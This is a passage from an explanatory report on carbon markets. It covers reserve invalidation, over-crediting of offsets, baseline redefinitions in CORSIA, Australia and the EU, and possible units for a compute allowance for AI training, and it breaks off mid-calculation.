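Perino (2018), in *New EU ETS Phase 4 rules temporarily puncture waterbed*, showed that invalidation changes this. Suppose the closure saves one tonne and a firm banks the spare allowance. The surplus grows by one, and at a rate of 24 per cent governments auction 0.24 fewer allowances the next year. The remaining 0.76 still counts towards the surplus, so they withhold 24 per cent of that a year later, and so on. After n years the reserve has absorbed

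1 − 0.76ⁿ

of the allowance, or 56 per cent after three years and 75 per cent after five. If the reserve is already above its limit, the same number of allowances becomes invalid, and total emissions fall by that much.

The effect is temporary because governments stop withholding allowances once the surplus is small enough. Cutting a tonne of emissions shortly before that point leaves little time for the cut to affect the reserve, and cutting a tonne afterwards frees an allowance for someone else to use. The timing of a climate policy therefore matters as well as its size.

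The 833–1,096 million band, which the EU added after Perino wrote, temporarily strengthens the effect. Within the band, one more allowance in circulation means one fewer at auction, so an extra tonne saved in 2025 could eventually remove a whole allowance. But the surplus fell by about 125 million during 2025, and two more falls of that size would take it below 833 million and end the effect.

Gerlagh, Heijmans and Rosendahl (2021), in *An endogenous emissions cap produces a green paradox*, found that a policy announced well in advance can raise total emissions. Suppose a government announces that it will close coal plants in ten years' time, which will save 10 tonnes. Firms expect allowances to be cheaper in future, so they have less reason to save them. Today's price falls and firms emit, say, 4 tonnes more, which makes the surplus 4 allowances smaller. The reserve takes in 24 per cent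 of the surplus each year, so after four years it has absorbed about 2.7 fewer allowances. By the time the plants close, governments have stopped withholding allowances, so other firms use the 10 that the closure frees. If the 2.7 allowances would otherwise have become invalid, total emissions rise by 2.7 tonnes.

This argument depends on firms looking many years ahead and trusting the announcement. A government can avoid the problem by cancelling some of its own allowances when it closes a plant.

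### The proposal to end invalidation

On 1 April 2026 the Commission proposed to stop invalidating allowances and keep the excess in the reserve. It argued in its *Questions and Answers on the EU ETS Market Stability Reserve* that a larger buffer would help in times of shortage or excessive price increases. It also said, correctly, that the change would have no immediate effect on the balance of the market, since an allowance in the reserve is out of circulation whether or not it is still valid. But the reserve can later release a valid allowance, which a firm can then use to cover a tonne of emissions. Without invalidation, extra abatement would again do more to delay emissions than to prevent them, unless the reserve never released the allowances.

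The Council, which represents the member states, wanted to suspend invalidation until the end of 2030 and then double the limit to 800 million allowances, according to The Brussels Times' *EU makes critical shift on surplus carbon allowances in landmark deal* (2026). The European Parliament voted to keep invalidation but raise the limit to 650 million from February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers split over carbon market reform as allowance rules face overhaul*.

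On 20 October negotiators agreed to keep the rule, with a limit of 700 million. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* adds that gradually lowering the limit is to be considered in the wider reform the Commission proposed in July. Parliament approved the deal on 24 November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions. Adnkronos' *Ets, l’Europarlamento cambia le regole del mercato della CO₂* reports that the Council still had to adopt it formally, and that supporters expect the larger reserve to help with shortages after the mid-2030s, when the cap will be much lower.

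The deal could affect the reserve almost immediately. Published figures indicate that the reserve will receive about 247 million allowances during 2026 and hold about 647 million at the end of the year. Those 247 million would become invalid under the old limit but remain valid under the new one. Allowances due to enter by August 2027 would then take the reserve to about 774 million. That is above the new limit, so invalidation would resume, and extra abatement could still reduce total emissions as Perino described. The main difference is that up to 300 million more allowances could eventually return to the market.

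### When an offset baseline is too generous

Offset credits add to supply from outside the cap, and a regulator who accepts them is relying on another baseline. The number of credits a project earns is

credits = estimated emissions without the project − actual emissions

The first term is an estimate of something that never happened, and overstating it loosens the cap, as it does in a baseline-and-credit scheme. If A and B have a cap of 140 tonnes and buy 20 credits from a project that avoided only 14 tonnes, net emissions are 6 tonnes higher than the cap was meant to allow, even though the firms' accounts balance.

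The seller of an offset credit gains from a generous baseline and usually knows the project better than the regulator does. The buyer has little reason to object, since the credit covers a tonne of emissions whether or not the reduction behind it was real. Owners with generous baselines are also the most likely to apply, as happened with optional entry to the American sulphur dioxide programme.

International credits were a large part of the EU's surplus. According to the European Commission, firms used 497 million credits to cover their emissions in 2013–2020. About 1.1 billion credits from 2008–2012 helped firms bank 1.75 billion allowances for the next phase. The total, about 1.6 billion credits, is more than the whole surplus at the end of 2025. The EU has not accepted international credits for compliance since 2021.

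California lets firms in its carbon market cover a limited share of their emissions with offset credits, most of which have come from forests. A forest's baseline is the carbon its trees would hold without the project, so a baseline that is too low favours the owner. The California rules compare a project with the average carbon stock of similar forests in its region. An owner whose forest holds more than the average can receive many credits at the start of the project for not cutting the forest down to that level.

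The regional averages can mix different kinds of forest. Suppose the average is 100 tonnes an acre because it combines dense, wet forest with sparse, dry forest. An owner whose dense forest holds 150 tonnes an acre earns 50 credits an acre. If comparable dense forest typically holds 140 tonnes, the rules' own logic justifies only 10 of those credits.

Badgley and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic over-crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program*, tested how often this had happened. They digitised the project records, calculated a new average for each project from government forest inventory plots with a similar mix of tree species, and recalculated the credits under California's formula. They estimated that 30.0 million credits, or 29.4 per cent of those they analysed, were excess, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 20.1 to 37.8 per cent. The excess credits were worth about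 $410 million at the market prices of the time.

The California Air Resources Board, which runs the scheme, disputed that its credits were inflated. It said its rules had gone through public review and objected that the researchers had used their own method. A different average does give a different result, and an average from fewer plots is less certain, which is one reason for the wide interval. But public review does not show that the regional averages suit the forests that owners actually enrolled. The researchers also corrected only one part of the baseline. They did not test whether owners would have cut their trees down to the average without the scheme, so the share of credits without a real benefit could be higher.

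*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst and colleagues, 2024) covers a wider range of credits. It combines 14 studies of 2,346 projects with 51 studies of similar activities that had earned no credits, using only experiments and careful comparisons. The projects had issued almost a billion credits, about a fifth of all those issued worldwide. The paper estimates that less than 16 per cent of these credits represented real reductions.

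| Type of project | Share of credits that were real reductions |
|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, an industrial gas | 68% |
| Avoiding deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying SF₆, another industrial gas | 16% |
| More efficient cooking stoves | 11% |
| Wind power | No significant reduction |
| Improved forest management | No significant reduction |

The figure for wind power is low because developers would probably have built the turbines without the credits, not because the turbines fail to replace fossil fuels. Researchers can study only projects with suitable data, which are not a random sample, so the 16 per cent may not apply to the other four-fifths of credits. Companies bought many of the credits voluntarily, and those purchases did not loosen any legal cap.

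A regulator can protect the cap by issuing one fewer allowance for each credit that firms use. A bad credit then wastes the buyer's money without raising emissions above the cap. Only limiting the number of credits that firms can use would reduce the excess emissions from bad credits but not eliminate them.

### Emissions can fall while allowances are cheap

A scheme with a large surplus can still reduce emissions if firms can bank allowances, because the chance of a higher price later can keep the current price above zero. Suppose A and B have more allowances than they need, but think there is an even chance that a tighter cap will raise the price to 45 in five years, and that otherwise allowances will be worthless. With β = 0.95 a year, an allowance is worth about 17.4 now. At that price A cuts 17.4 tonnes and B cuts 5.8, even though neither has to.

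A price floor can have a similar effect, and Ramseur compares RGGI's early allowance price to a carbon tax. The auctions had raised more than $2.2 billion by 2015, and the states spent much of it on energy efficiency. He thinks this spending probably reduced emissions somewhat, but that the cap itself had little direct effect.

Bayer and Aklin (2020), in *The European Union Emissions Trading System reduced CO2 emissions despite low prices*, estimated the carbon market's effect on emissions in Europe, where allowances were cheap for most of the period they studied. They used a statistical method called generalised synthetic control to predict what the covered sectors would have emitted without the market, based on emissions from uncovered sectors in the same countries, emissions in the years before the market, and national income. Actual emissions were about 1.2 billion tonnes lower than predicted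 over 2008–2016, a reduction equal to 3.8 per cent of the countries' total emissions. As a share of the covered sectors' emissions alone, the reduction was larger.

The estimate may be inaccurate because power stations and heavy industry differ from transport and farming, the sectors they are compared with. The financial crisis hit industry particularly hard, and adjusting for national income may not fully capture this. Subsidies for wind and solar power also reduced emissions from power stations in the same years, so the method may attribute some of their effect to the carbon market. However, if the market also led sectors outside it to emit less, the comparison would understate its effect.

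A reduction in those years also left firms with more allowances to bank. Under the original rules, firms could have used those allowances to emit the same 1.2 billion tonnes later. The EU has since invalidated 3.2 billion allowances, which makes it more likely that a good part of the reduction will last.

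## Changing the baseline or the cap after a scheme has started

The RGGI states cut their cap by 45 per cent in the scheme's sixth year, and the EU has rewritten the rules of its reserve more than once. These changes are easy to notice because they alter the published supply of allowances. Governments can also change the reference year, data, unit, scope or formula they use to calculate the cap or each firm's share. Redefining the baseline in this way can loosen a scheme without changing its official target.

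### How a new baseline moves the cap

A government that wants emissions to fall by a fraction r below a baseline sets

cap = baseline × (1 − r)

A baseline that is 10 per cent higher therefore raises the cap by 10 per cent, whatever the value of r. In the two-firm market, raising the baseline from 200 to 220 tonnes raises the cap from 140 to 154. Ministers can still advertise a 30 per cent cut, but A and B, which would have emitted 200 tonnes without the scheme, now have to cut 46 tonnes instead of 60. The allowance price falls from 45 to 34.5. To issue 154 allowances without changing the baseline, ministers would have had to lower the advertised cut to 23 per cent.

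A baseline set too high after a scheme has started weakens modest targets most, as an overstated first baseline does. If the baseline is 10 per cent too high, a 10 per cent reduction target loses nine-tenths of its real effect, while a 60 per cent target loses only about 7 per cent.

The table shows six kinds of change in the same market, starting from a baseline of 200 tonnes and a cap of 140.

| What changes | Example | New cap |
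|---|---|---|
| Base year | The regulator replaces the old year with a busier one of 220 tonnes | 154 |
| Measured data | An audit finds that the firms had emitted 190 tonnes, not 200 | 133 |
| Unit | A tenth of the baseline is methane, and a tonne of methane now counts as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide instead of 25 | 141.7 |
| Scope | Firm C joins with emissions of 60 tonnes | 182 |
| Growth adjustment | The baseline follows output, which has grown by 10 per cent | 154 |
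| Decline path | The cap falls by 5 tonnes a year instead of 10 | 140 at first, then higher than planned |

A higher cap does not always make a scheme looser. Climate scientists have raised their estimate of methane's warming effect, and if the regulator uses the new figure for both the baseline and the firms' annual reports, the baseline and reported emissions rise together. If it updates only the baseline, the firms gain 1.7 allowances without reducing their emissions.

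Widening a scheme's scope can also change the overall cut. If firm C joins, adding 42 allowances to the cap keeps the cut at 30 per cent. Adding 60 would reduce it to 23 per cent, because C would not have to cut anything. The timing of the increase matters too. Under a plan in the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026), operators of waste incinerators would surrender allowances for 25 per cent of their emissions in 2031, rising in equal steps to 100 per cent in 2034. If the EU raised its cap by the incinerators' full emissions in 2031, the operators would need only a quarter of the extra allowances that year, and other firms could use the rest.

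Changes to a decline path are harder to judge by eye. If a cap starts at C and falls by a fixed amount d each year, the total number of allowances issued before it reaches zero is roughly

C² / (2d)

Raising the starting cap by 10 per cent adds 21 per cent to the total number of allowances issued before the cap reaches zero, because firms receive more allowances each year and for more years. Lowering the annual reduction by 10 per cent adds 11 per cent. If a redefined baseline raises both the starting cap and the annual reduction by 10 per cent, the cap still reaches zero on the original date and the total grows by 10 per cent.

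### Aviation: removing the pandemic year

In 2016 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, adopted the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA). The scheme does not limit what airlines emit. It makes them buy offset credits when total emissions on participating routes exceed a baseline, so a higher baseline means fewer credits. Each airline's obligation is

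credits owed = airline's emissions × (E − B) / E

where E is total emissions on the participating routes in that year and B is the baseline. If E is below B, nobody owes anything.

ICAO's members originally set the baseline at the average of 2019 and 2020 emissions. They expected air traffic to keep growing and wanted to hold net emissions at about the 2020 level. Then the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, and emissions from international flights fell by more than half. In June 2020 ICAO's council dropped 2020 from the baseline for the 2021–2023 pilot phase, leaving only 2019. In October 2022 the assembly set the baseline for 2024–2035 at 85 per cent of 2019 emissions.

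The table below sets 2019 emissions at 100 and 2020 emissions at 40, which is roughly the level they fell to. The first row instead assumes the ordinary growth negotiators expected, which would have put 2020 emissions at 104.

| Baseline | Level | Credits owed if emissions are 95 | Credits owed if emissions are 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2020 average without a pandemic | 102 | 0 | 8 |
| 2019–2020 average with the pandemic | 70 | 25 | 40 |
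| 2019 alone | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| 85 per cent of 2019 | 85 | 10 | 25 |

Airlines argued in 2020 that they would pay far more under the original formula than governments had intended, at a time when many were close to bankruptcy. Participation was voluntary until 2027, so some countries might also have left. Environmental groups replied that airlines would owe nothing for years if ICAO used 2019 alone, and that the industry could not expect to keep only the parts of a formula that suited it. The groups were right about the pilot phase, from 2021 to 2023, when emissions stayed below the 2019 level and no airline had to offset anything.

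ICAO weakened the scheme relative to the formula that governments had signed, because both new baselines are looser. But compared with the 102 that governments probably expected, a baseline of 100 is slightly stricter and 85 is much stricter.

The assembly also changed how the total is divided among airlines. Under the original rules, at least 70 per cent of an airline's obligation for 2033–2035 would have depended on the growth of its own emissions. The new share is 15 per cent, and growth across the whole sector determines the rest. This lowers the obligations of fast-growing airlines and raises those of slow-growing ones, without changing the industry's total.

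The European Commission concluded in July 2026 that countries had not yet strengthened CORSIA enough. It proposed bringing flights from Europe to airports within 5,000 kilometres into the EU's carbon market and reassessing CORSIA in 2032. If CORSIA is working well by then, the EU would withdraw from most of these routes. If not, the Commission may propose covering all departing flights.

### Australia: from adjustable to declining baselines

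Australia's Safeguard Mechanism began in July 2016 and applies to industrial sites that emit more than 100,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases a year. It gives each site a baseline and has never set a fixed number of allowances. For most sites, the first baseline was their highest annual emissions from 2009–10 to 2013–14. Like the best-year rule in Los Angeles, this set baselines well above normal emissions.

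Owners could also apply for a higher baseline, for example if they expected to expand. In 2019 the government began moving sites to baselines that followed their output, because the historical figures were out of date. The conservative government of the time was paying for emission cuts elsewhere in the economy. It wanted the mechanism to stop large sites from cancelling out those cuts, but without holding back growth. Critics said the baselines hardly limited emissions, because they rose whenever a company needed to emit more. Emissions from covered sites rose from about 131 million tonnes in 2016–17 to about 137 million in 2021–22.

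A new Labor government reversed the direction. Parliament passed its reform in March 2023, and since July of that year a site's baseline has been

baseline = output × emissions intensity × decline factor

The decline factor started at 0.951 and falls by 0.049 a year for most sites, reaching 0.657 in 2029–30. The intensity figure starts close to each site's past intensity and moves to the industry average by then, which removes most of the slack in the old baselines. The mechanism now works as a baseline-and-credit scheme.

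If a site's output and intensity stay constant, its baseline falls from 100 to 65.7 by 2029–30. If its output grows by 20 per cent, the baseline falls to 78.8. Output would have to grow by about 52 per cent to cancel the whole decline, so the reform is much less exposed to growth than China's benchmark for power stations.

The government kept baselines linked to output so that companies would not have to close or stop expanding. Manufacturers facing strong foreign competition can qualify for baselines that fall by as little as 1 per cent a year. The conservative opposition voted against the reform and called it a carbon tax. The Greens, whose votes the government needed, wanted to ban new coal and gas projects but accepted a legal requirement to keep total emissions within 1,233 million tonnes for the ten years to June 2030 and 100 million tonnes in the last of those years.

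Those limits apply to net emissions, meaning emissions minus the offset credits that companies hand in. Companies may use as many Australian offset credits as they like, so emissions at the sites can remain well above 100 million tonnes. The quality of the credits therefore matters as much as the decline factor.

### The EU's proposal of July 2026

The EU already has a fixed cap, so its latest proposal would mainly change how fast the cap falls. Under current law, the annual reduction factor is 4.4 per cent from 2028, with no end date. On 17 July 2026, the European Commission proposed lowering it to 3.7 per cent for 2031–2035 and 1.7 per cent from 2036.

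The table below applies these figures to a simplified version of the scheme, with a fixed reference quantity of 100 and a cap of 40 in 2030. The last column shows a fallback in the proposal, a factor of 2.7 per cent after 2035 if suitable international credits are not available.

| | Current 4.4% | Proposed 3.7%, then 1.7% | Fallback 3.7%, then 2.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap in 2035 | 18.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
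| Cap in 2039 | 0.4 | 14.7 | 10.7 |
| First year without new allowances | 2040 | 2048 | 2043 |
| Total issued, 2031–2040 | 162 | 226.5 | 211.5 |
| Total issued from 2031 until zero | 162 | 269.9 | 219.4 |

The proposed path allows about two-thirds more emissions in total. Only a tenth of the increase comes before 2036, and two-fifths comes after 2040, so a comparison that stops in 2035 or 2040 leaves out much of it. Because firms can bank allowances, a larger expected supply in the 2040s can still lower the price today.

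The Commission's summary gives the reduction factors but not the cumulative totals. Graichen, Gores and colleagues (2026) at the Öko-Institut, a German research institute, calculated the totals in *Out of balance*. They estimate that the current cap for 2031–2040 is about 3,500 million allowances and that the slower decline would add 1,600 million, or 45 per cent, compared with 40 per cent in the simplified version. They also expect the cap to come close to zero around 2039 under current rules and 2048 under the proposal.

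Dwyer (2026), in *Q&A*, reports two estimates from critics of the changes. The environmental group WWF estimates that they would allow 2 billion extra tonnes, and Michael Bloss, a Green member of the European Parliament, puts the figure at about 1.4 billion. Using different end years could alone produce a gap of that size.

#### Whether the new path meets the climate target

The Commission says keeping the 4.4 per cent factor would be unrealistic and go further than EU law requires. It points out that the EU chose this factor to meet its 2030 target. The 2040 target is to cut net emissions across the economy by 90 per cent from their 1990 level, and the Commission considers the new path consistent with it.

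Graichen and colleagues partly agree. They find that the proposed cap for 2035 is slightly stricter than the EU's international pledge for that year requires, and that the cap for 2040 is well aligned with the 2040 target.

The EU made its 2040 climate target easier to meet while keeping the official figure at a 90 per cent cut in net emissions from 1990 levels. In December 2025 Parliament and the member states agreed that credits from outside the EU could supply up to five percentage points of that cut, according to EUobserver's *Parliament and council finally strike deal on EU 2040 climate target* (2025). The EU's independent scientific advisers said this would in effect lower the domestic cut to 85 per cent. Net emissions within the EU could then be 15 per cent of their 1990 level instead of 10, which is 50 per cent more. This changes the target's scope, since the EU now counts reductions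 in places it previously left out.

#### Supply from outside the cap

Graichen and colleagues are more concerned about the number of allowances that could reach the market on top of the cap. They estimate the supply for 2031–2040 as follows.

| Source | Allowances (million) |
|---|---|
| Cap under current rules | 3,500 |
| Slower decline of the cap | 1,600 |
| Allowances to pay for carbon removals | 250 |
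| Surplus that firms carry over from before 2031 | 600 |
| Allowances in the Market Stability Reserve | 1,000 |
| Investment Booster, a fund for early investment in clean industry | 400 |
| Total | About 7,300 |

Emissions on a path that meets the 2040 target would be about 5,400 million tonnes, so supply could exceed them by 35 per cent. That is an upper estimate, because the reserve would probably not release everything it holds. The calculation also assumes that the EU stops invalidating allowances in the reserve from 2027, but negotiators have since agreed to keep invalidating those above 700 million. Without any allowances from the reserve, supply would still exceed emissions by about 18 per cent.

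The removals show how an apparently neutral change can loosen a cap. The Commission would auction 250 million extra allowances and use the money to have the same number of tonnes of carbon dioxide removed from the air and stored permanently. If it can afford only part of that amount, net emissions rise. In its own modelling, the cheaper method, which captures carbon dioxide from burning plant material, costs €171 a tonne in 2030 and €148 in 2040. Allowances cost about €85 in September 2026, according to Euractiv's *Un député européen souhaite faciliter la décarbonisation industrielle à court terme*. At that price, the sales would pay for about 142 million tonnes of removals at €150 a tonne, leaving 108 million tonnes of extra emissions unmatched by removals. If allowances rose to €135, the sales would pay for 225 million tonnes.

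The international credits have a stronger safeguard. The EU would buy up to 260 million credits for 2036–2040 with auction revenue, and firms would not hand them in directly. ICAP's *EU Commission publishes EU ETS review proposal* (2026) says the Commission must report on the supply and quality of credits by January 2033. If good credits are unavailable or too expensive, the reduction factor rises to 2.7 per cent from 2036. This protects the cap from a shortage of credits, but not from credits whose baselines are too generous.

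#### Changes to the reserve

The Commission also wants to cut the share of a large surplus that the reserve withholds from 24 per cent to 12 per cent, starting in 2028. At a surplus of 1,200 million allowances, the reserve would take in 144 million a year instead of 288 million. The threshold for applying the full rate would fall from 1,096 million to 947 million, the point at which 12 per cent of the surplus equals the amount above the lower threshold of 833 million. Graichen and colleagues expect the lower rate to have little effect because they project that the surplus will mostly stay between the two thresholds, where the reserve withholds everything above the lower one. From 2029 both thresholds would fall by 4 per cent a year, so the reserve would act on smaller surpluses.

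In a less conspicuous change, officials would subtract from their measure of the surplus a net 173 million allowances that airlines used between 2012 and 2023. At the end of 2025, this would have reduced the surplus from 1,023 million to 850 million, and the amount withheld from 190 million to about 17 million. The change favours emitters, but it also makes the measure more accurate, because no one can use those allowances again.

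#### Where the proposal stands

As of early December 2026 the proposal was not law. Environment ministers discussed it on 12 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Environment Council* (2026). Sweden and the Netherlands wanted stricter rules, while Italy, Poland and Greece worried about costs, and both sides said they had enough votes to block the other. Bloomberg's *Ireland Floats EU Carbon Reform Tweaks to Advance Divisive Talks* describes a compromise that Ireland proposed in November as chair of the talks. The compromise would set the reduction factor after 2035 between 1.7 and 2.7 per cent, with a slower decline if the EU expected to buy more credits. A later draft left ministers to decide the date for reaching zero at a meeting beginning on 11 December, according to European Pravda, a Ukrainian news site.

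Parliament was divided too. UA.News' *Three European Parliament groups oppose weakening ETS* reports that the Socialists, the liberal Renew group and the Greens wanted to keep a higher factor until the end of the 2030s. Parliament's negotiators reached a compromise on 2 December, with a committee vote planned for 7 December. Under the compromise, the Commission would instead start by selling allowances from within the existing cap to pay for removals. Extra allowances would be issued only as it bought removals, one for each tonne. The Swedish report *Nya klimatministerns tvärvändning*, in Miljö & Utveckling, puts the planned purchases at 120 million tonnes or more. The full Parliament and the member states would then have to negotiate a common text, which EU leaders hoped to have by the end of March 2027.

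### Why governments revise

Some revisions respond to information that nobody had when the scheme began. ICAO's members could not have known in 2016 that a pandemic would sharply reduce air traffic in one of their two base years. Regulators also learn how much firms emit only once firms have to report it, and a scheme that could never use better data could not correct its first mistakes.

Economic shocks create pressure to act quickly. The EU was preparing its proposal while energy prices were rising because of the war between the United States and Iran, according to CNA's *EU reforms carbon market under pressure from industry*. A temporary shock is a poor reason for a permanent change, and the proposed reduction factors would continue to affect supply long after energy prices had settled. A price floor and ceiling can deal with some shocks without new legislation.

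Lobbying usually comes from those with the most to gain. A higher cap saves a steelmaker a large and easily calculated sum, while the harm from the extra emissions is spread thinly across people around the world, many not yet born. Dwyer reports that in March 2026 ten countries, including Italy, Hungary and Poland, told the Commission that the carbon market was an "existential risk" to important industries. Spain, the Netherlands and five others later urged the Commission not to weaken the system. Firms also disagree, because those that have invested in clean equipment or hold many banked allowances lose when the allowance price falls.

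A parliament cannot stop a later one from changing its laws, so firms may doubt that a cap will last. Suppose A can buy equipment that cuts emissions at a cost of 42 per tonne. With a cap of 140 and a price of 45, it should invest. But if A sees an even chance that a new government will raise the cap to 154, the expected price is 39.75, which is less than 42, so A waits. If other firms also wait, fewer have clean equipment when the new government takes office. Meeting the old cap then costs more, and the case for relaxing it looks stronger. Doubts about a cap can therefore help bring about the change that firms expected.

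The EU's second carbon market, for heating and road fuel, faces this problem before it has opened. Governments have delayed it once, and Poland, Hungary, Czechia and Slovakia still object to its cost. Eight other countries wrote to the Commission on 23 November asking it to keep to the 2028 start date, Adnkronos reported. A household choosing a new boiler has reason to wonder whether the carbon price will take effect.

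### Telling a correction from a weakening

The most useful check is to compare the total number of allowances before and after the change, from the present until the cap reaches zero, including credits and likely releases from any reserve. For a scheme without a cap, the comparison is of total emissions at several plausible levels of output. A correction should change the total by about the size of the error. If an audit finds that A and B's baseline should have been 210 tonnes instead of 200, a 30 per cent target justifies 7 more allowances. If the government adds 20, the error does not account for the other 13.

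Another test is whether the government would have made the same kind of change if the error had favoured firms. ICAO removed an unusually quiet year from its baseline, which would have raised airlines' costs. Russia and Ukraine kept a base year that gave them a huge surplus, and other countries did not limit Ukraine's gain from it until 2012. The EU's record over two decades is more balanced, since it raised its reduction factor in several steps from 1.74 to 4.4 per cent before proposing to lower it.

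Recent changes to the EU's free allocation look less symmetrical. New benchmarks for heat and fuel cut free allowances in 2026, and within months negotiators had agreed to give back about 121 million. Industry would probably have pressed less urgently for a correction if it had received too many. The Brussels Times' *EU strikes carbon deal giving energy-intensive sectors millions in free allowances* reports that the 121 million includes 28 million allowances that were not allocated because some plants failed to meet conditions such as energy audits.

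Changes also differ in whether the rule for making them existed beforehand. If a law states that baselines will fall by 4.9 percentage points a year, or that a shortage of credits will trigger a faster decline, firms can plan for the change and have less to gain from lobbying when it is made. Many laws fix only the date of a review. The EU, for example, had to review its carbon market in 2026 but was not obliged to choose 1.7 per cent.

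| Change | Effect on the total | Symmetrical? | Rule fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORSIA's move to 2019 alone | Fewer offsets than the original formula, about as many as negotiators had expected | Doubtful | No |
| Australia's 2023 reform | Lower baselines at any given output | Baselines rise and fall with output | Decline rates fixed until 2030 |
| The EU's slower decline | About two-thirds more allowances from 2031 until zero | The EU has also tightened the factor | Only the review |
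| The EU's new measure of its surplus | Fewer allowances withheld | Partly | No |

The last row is marked "partly" because officials would still count allowances that governments have used to meet their national targets for other sectors. Graichen and colleagues suggest subtracting these allowances too, which would reduce the measured surplus further.

A change can fail these tests and still be right. If meeting a cap would do more harm than the emissions it prevents, the government should raise the cap. The tests help to identify when a government is raising a cap but describing the change as something else, so that the public can judge the decision on its merits.

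### Safeguards

If a legislature writes each year's cap into law as a number of tonnes, later revisions to the base year or its data don't change the cap automatically, and anyone who wants to raise it has to propose a larger number. Australia's law sets a single limit of 1,233 million tonnes for a whole decade. The EU's annual caps are also absolute, but people discuss them as percentages of a reference quantity that few could name. A change described as "from 4.4 to 1.7 per cent" attracts less attention than the same change described as "1.6 billion more tonnes by 2040".

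A cap set as an absolute number of allowances needs an agreed method for adjusting it when the scheme adds or drops an industry. Otherwise a government would have to choose between leaving new industries out and making them share a cap that was set without them. The simplest rule is to add allowances equal to the new industry's verified emissions, reduced by the same percentage as everyone else's, and to remove allowances in the same way when an industry leaves.

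Independent advisers can calculate the effect of a change before legislators vote. They need access to the data, and they are more useful if the government must respond publicly when it rejects their advice, as the British government must with its Climate Change Committee. But they cannot prevent a change, and the EU kept foreign credits even after its advisers explained how they would affect the 2040 target.

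Regulators should also report results under both the old and new definitions for several years. For example, if airline emissions were 110 per cent of their 2019 level, obligations would equal 40 per cent of the 2019 level under CORSIA's original formula, 10 per cent under a baseline of 2019 alone and 25 per cent under the current rule. Reporting these figures takes very little work, because the regulator already has the data. It is harder when the change replaces one way of measuring emissions with another, because firms may have to keep both sets of records for a time.

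If a redefinition leaves firms with allowances they would not otherwise have had, the regulator can cancel the extra allowances. This is easiest before the government has issued them. If firms have already traded them, the regulator can issue fewer new allowances instead, as RGGI's states did. If the government would have auctioned those new allowances, it bears part of the cost in lost sales, although the higher price on the rest may make up for it.

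## What a compute allowance would count

Emissions schemes differ in how they set baselines and caps, but they all count tonnes of gas. Compute has no equally obvious unit. A government that wanted to issue compute allowances would have to choose one and then decide which of a company's computations require an allowance. Two caps that each require a 30 per cent cut could have very different effects depending on these choices.

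### Four possible units

A regulator could count the operations in a training run, the hours that chips run, the capacity of the chips in a data centre, or the electricity they draw.

| Unit | Who holds the data | What it misses | Effect of a more efficient chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP in a training run | The developer | Experiments and other work outside the run | None, since the run needs the same number of allowances |
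| Chip-hours in H100-equivalents | The developer and any cloud company that rents it the chips | How hard each chip worked, and on what | Each hour costs more allowances, in proportion to the chip's rated speed |
| Installed capacity | Chipmakers and data centre owners | Whether the chips are running, and for whom | Each chip takes up more of the cap |
| Electricity | Utilities and data centre operators | What the chips did with the power | The same allowances cover more computation |

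The research organisation Epoch AI compares companies' computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single H100, an AI chip that Nvidia launched in 2022. To convert another chip to this unit, Epoch AI divides the number of 8-bit operations the chip can theoretically perform per second by the H100's figure of 1,979 trillion (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026).

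Theoretical performance is only a rough guide to useful work, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that it does not necessarily correspond to usefulness for large-scale training. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* gives the example of an Nvidia system that splits the work of running a model between different sets of chips, whereas in a conventional cluster every chip runs the whole model. The same chips can deliver very different amounts of usable compute in these two arrangements. If the cap is in chip-hours, a developer that gets more work out of each chip can do more computation with the same allowances. A cap in FLOP would prevent this, but the regulator would have to rely on records that only the developer has.

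Installed capacity is the easiest of the four for outsiders to estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, based on earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and the press. American export law already uses a similar measure. Under a rule issued in November 2026, suppliers need a licence to send chips to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. But capacity does not show how much the chips are used. A cap on it could also fall on the wrong company. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their chips, so a cap on owners would apply to cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon.

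Electricity is already widely metered, but a cap in megawatt-hours would allow more computing whenever companies bought more efficient chips. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB200 provides about 76 per cent more computing capacity per watt than the older H100. The regulator would also have to decide whether to meter the whole data centre or only its computing equipment, because the whole centre can draw 1.1 to 1.7 times as much power as the equipment.

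### Converting a fleet of chips

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 H100s and 10,000 GB200s for 30 days, or 720 hours. Epoch AI counts a GB200 as 2.53 H100-equivalents, so the fleet's capacity is

10,000 × 1 + 10,000 × 2.53 = 35,300 H100-equivalents

and its use over the month is

35,300 × 720 = 25.4 million H100-hours

Turning this into FLOP takes two more figures:

FLOP = H100-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × utilisation

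Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach. Peak speed depends on numerical precision, which is the number of bits the chip uses to store each number. An H100 performs 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second at 8-bit precision and about half as many at 16-bit. With 8-bit precision and an assumed utilisation of 35 per cent, the month's work comes to 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Other assumptions give quite different results:

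| | 35% utilisation | 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit precision | 6.3 × 10^25 | 9.1 × 10^25 |
| 16-bit precision | 3.2 × 10^25 | 4.5 × 10^25 |

The same number of H100-hours can therefore represent amounts of computation that differ by a factor of almost three. The fleet's computing equipment would draw about 35.4 megawatts and use about 25.5 gigawatt-hours over the month. If the developer used that electricity to run only GB200s, it would have about a fifth more capacity.

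A regulator can check the result against the model itself. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, describe a hardware-based method like the one above and a second method based on the model's parameters. As a rule of thumb, training an ordinary language model takes 6 FLOP for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of a word in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of data would need

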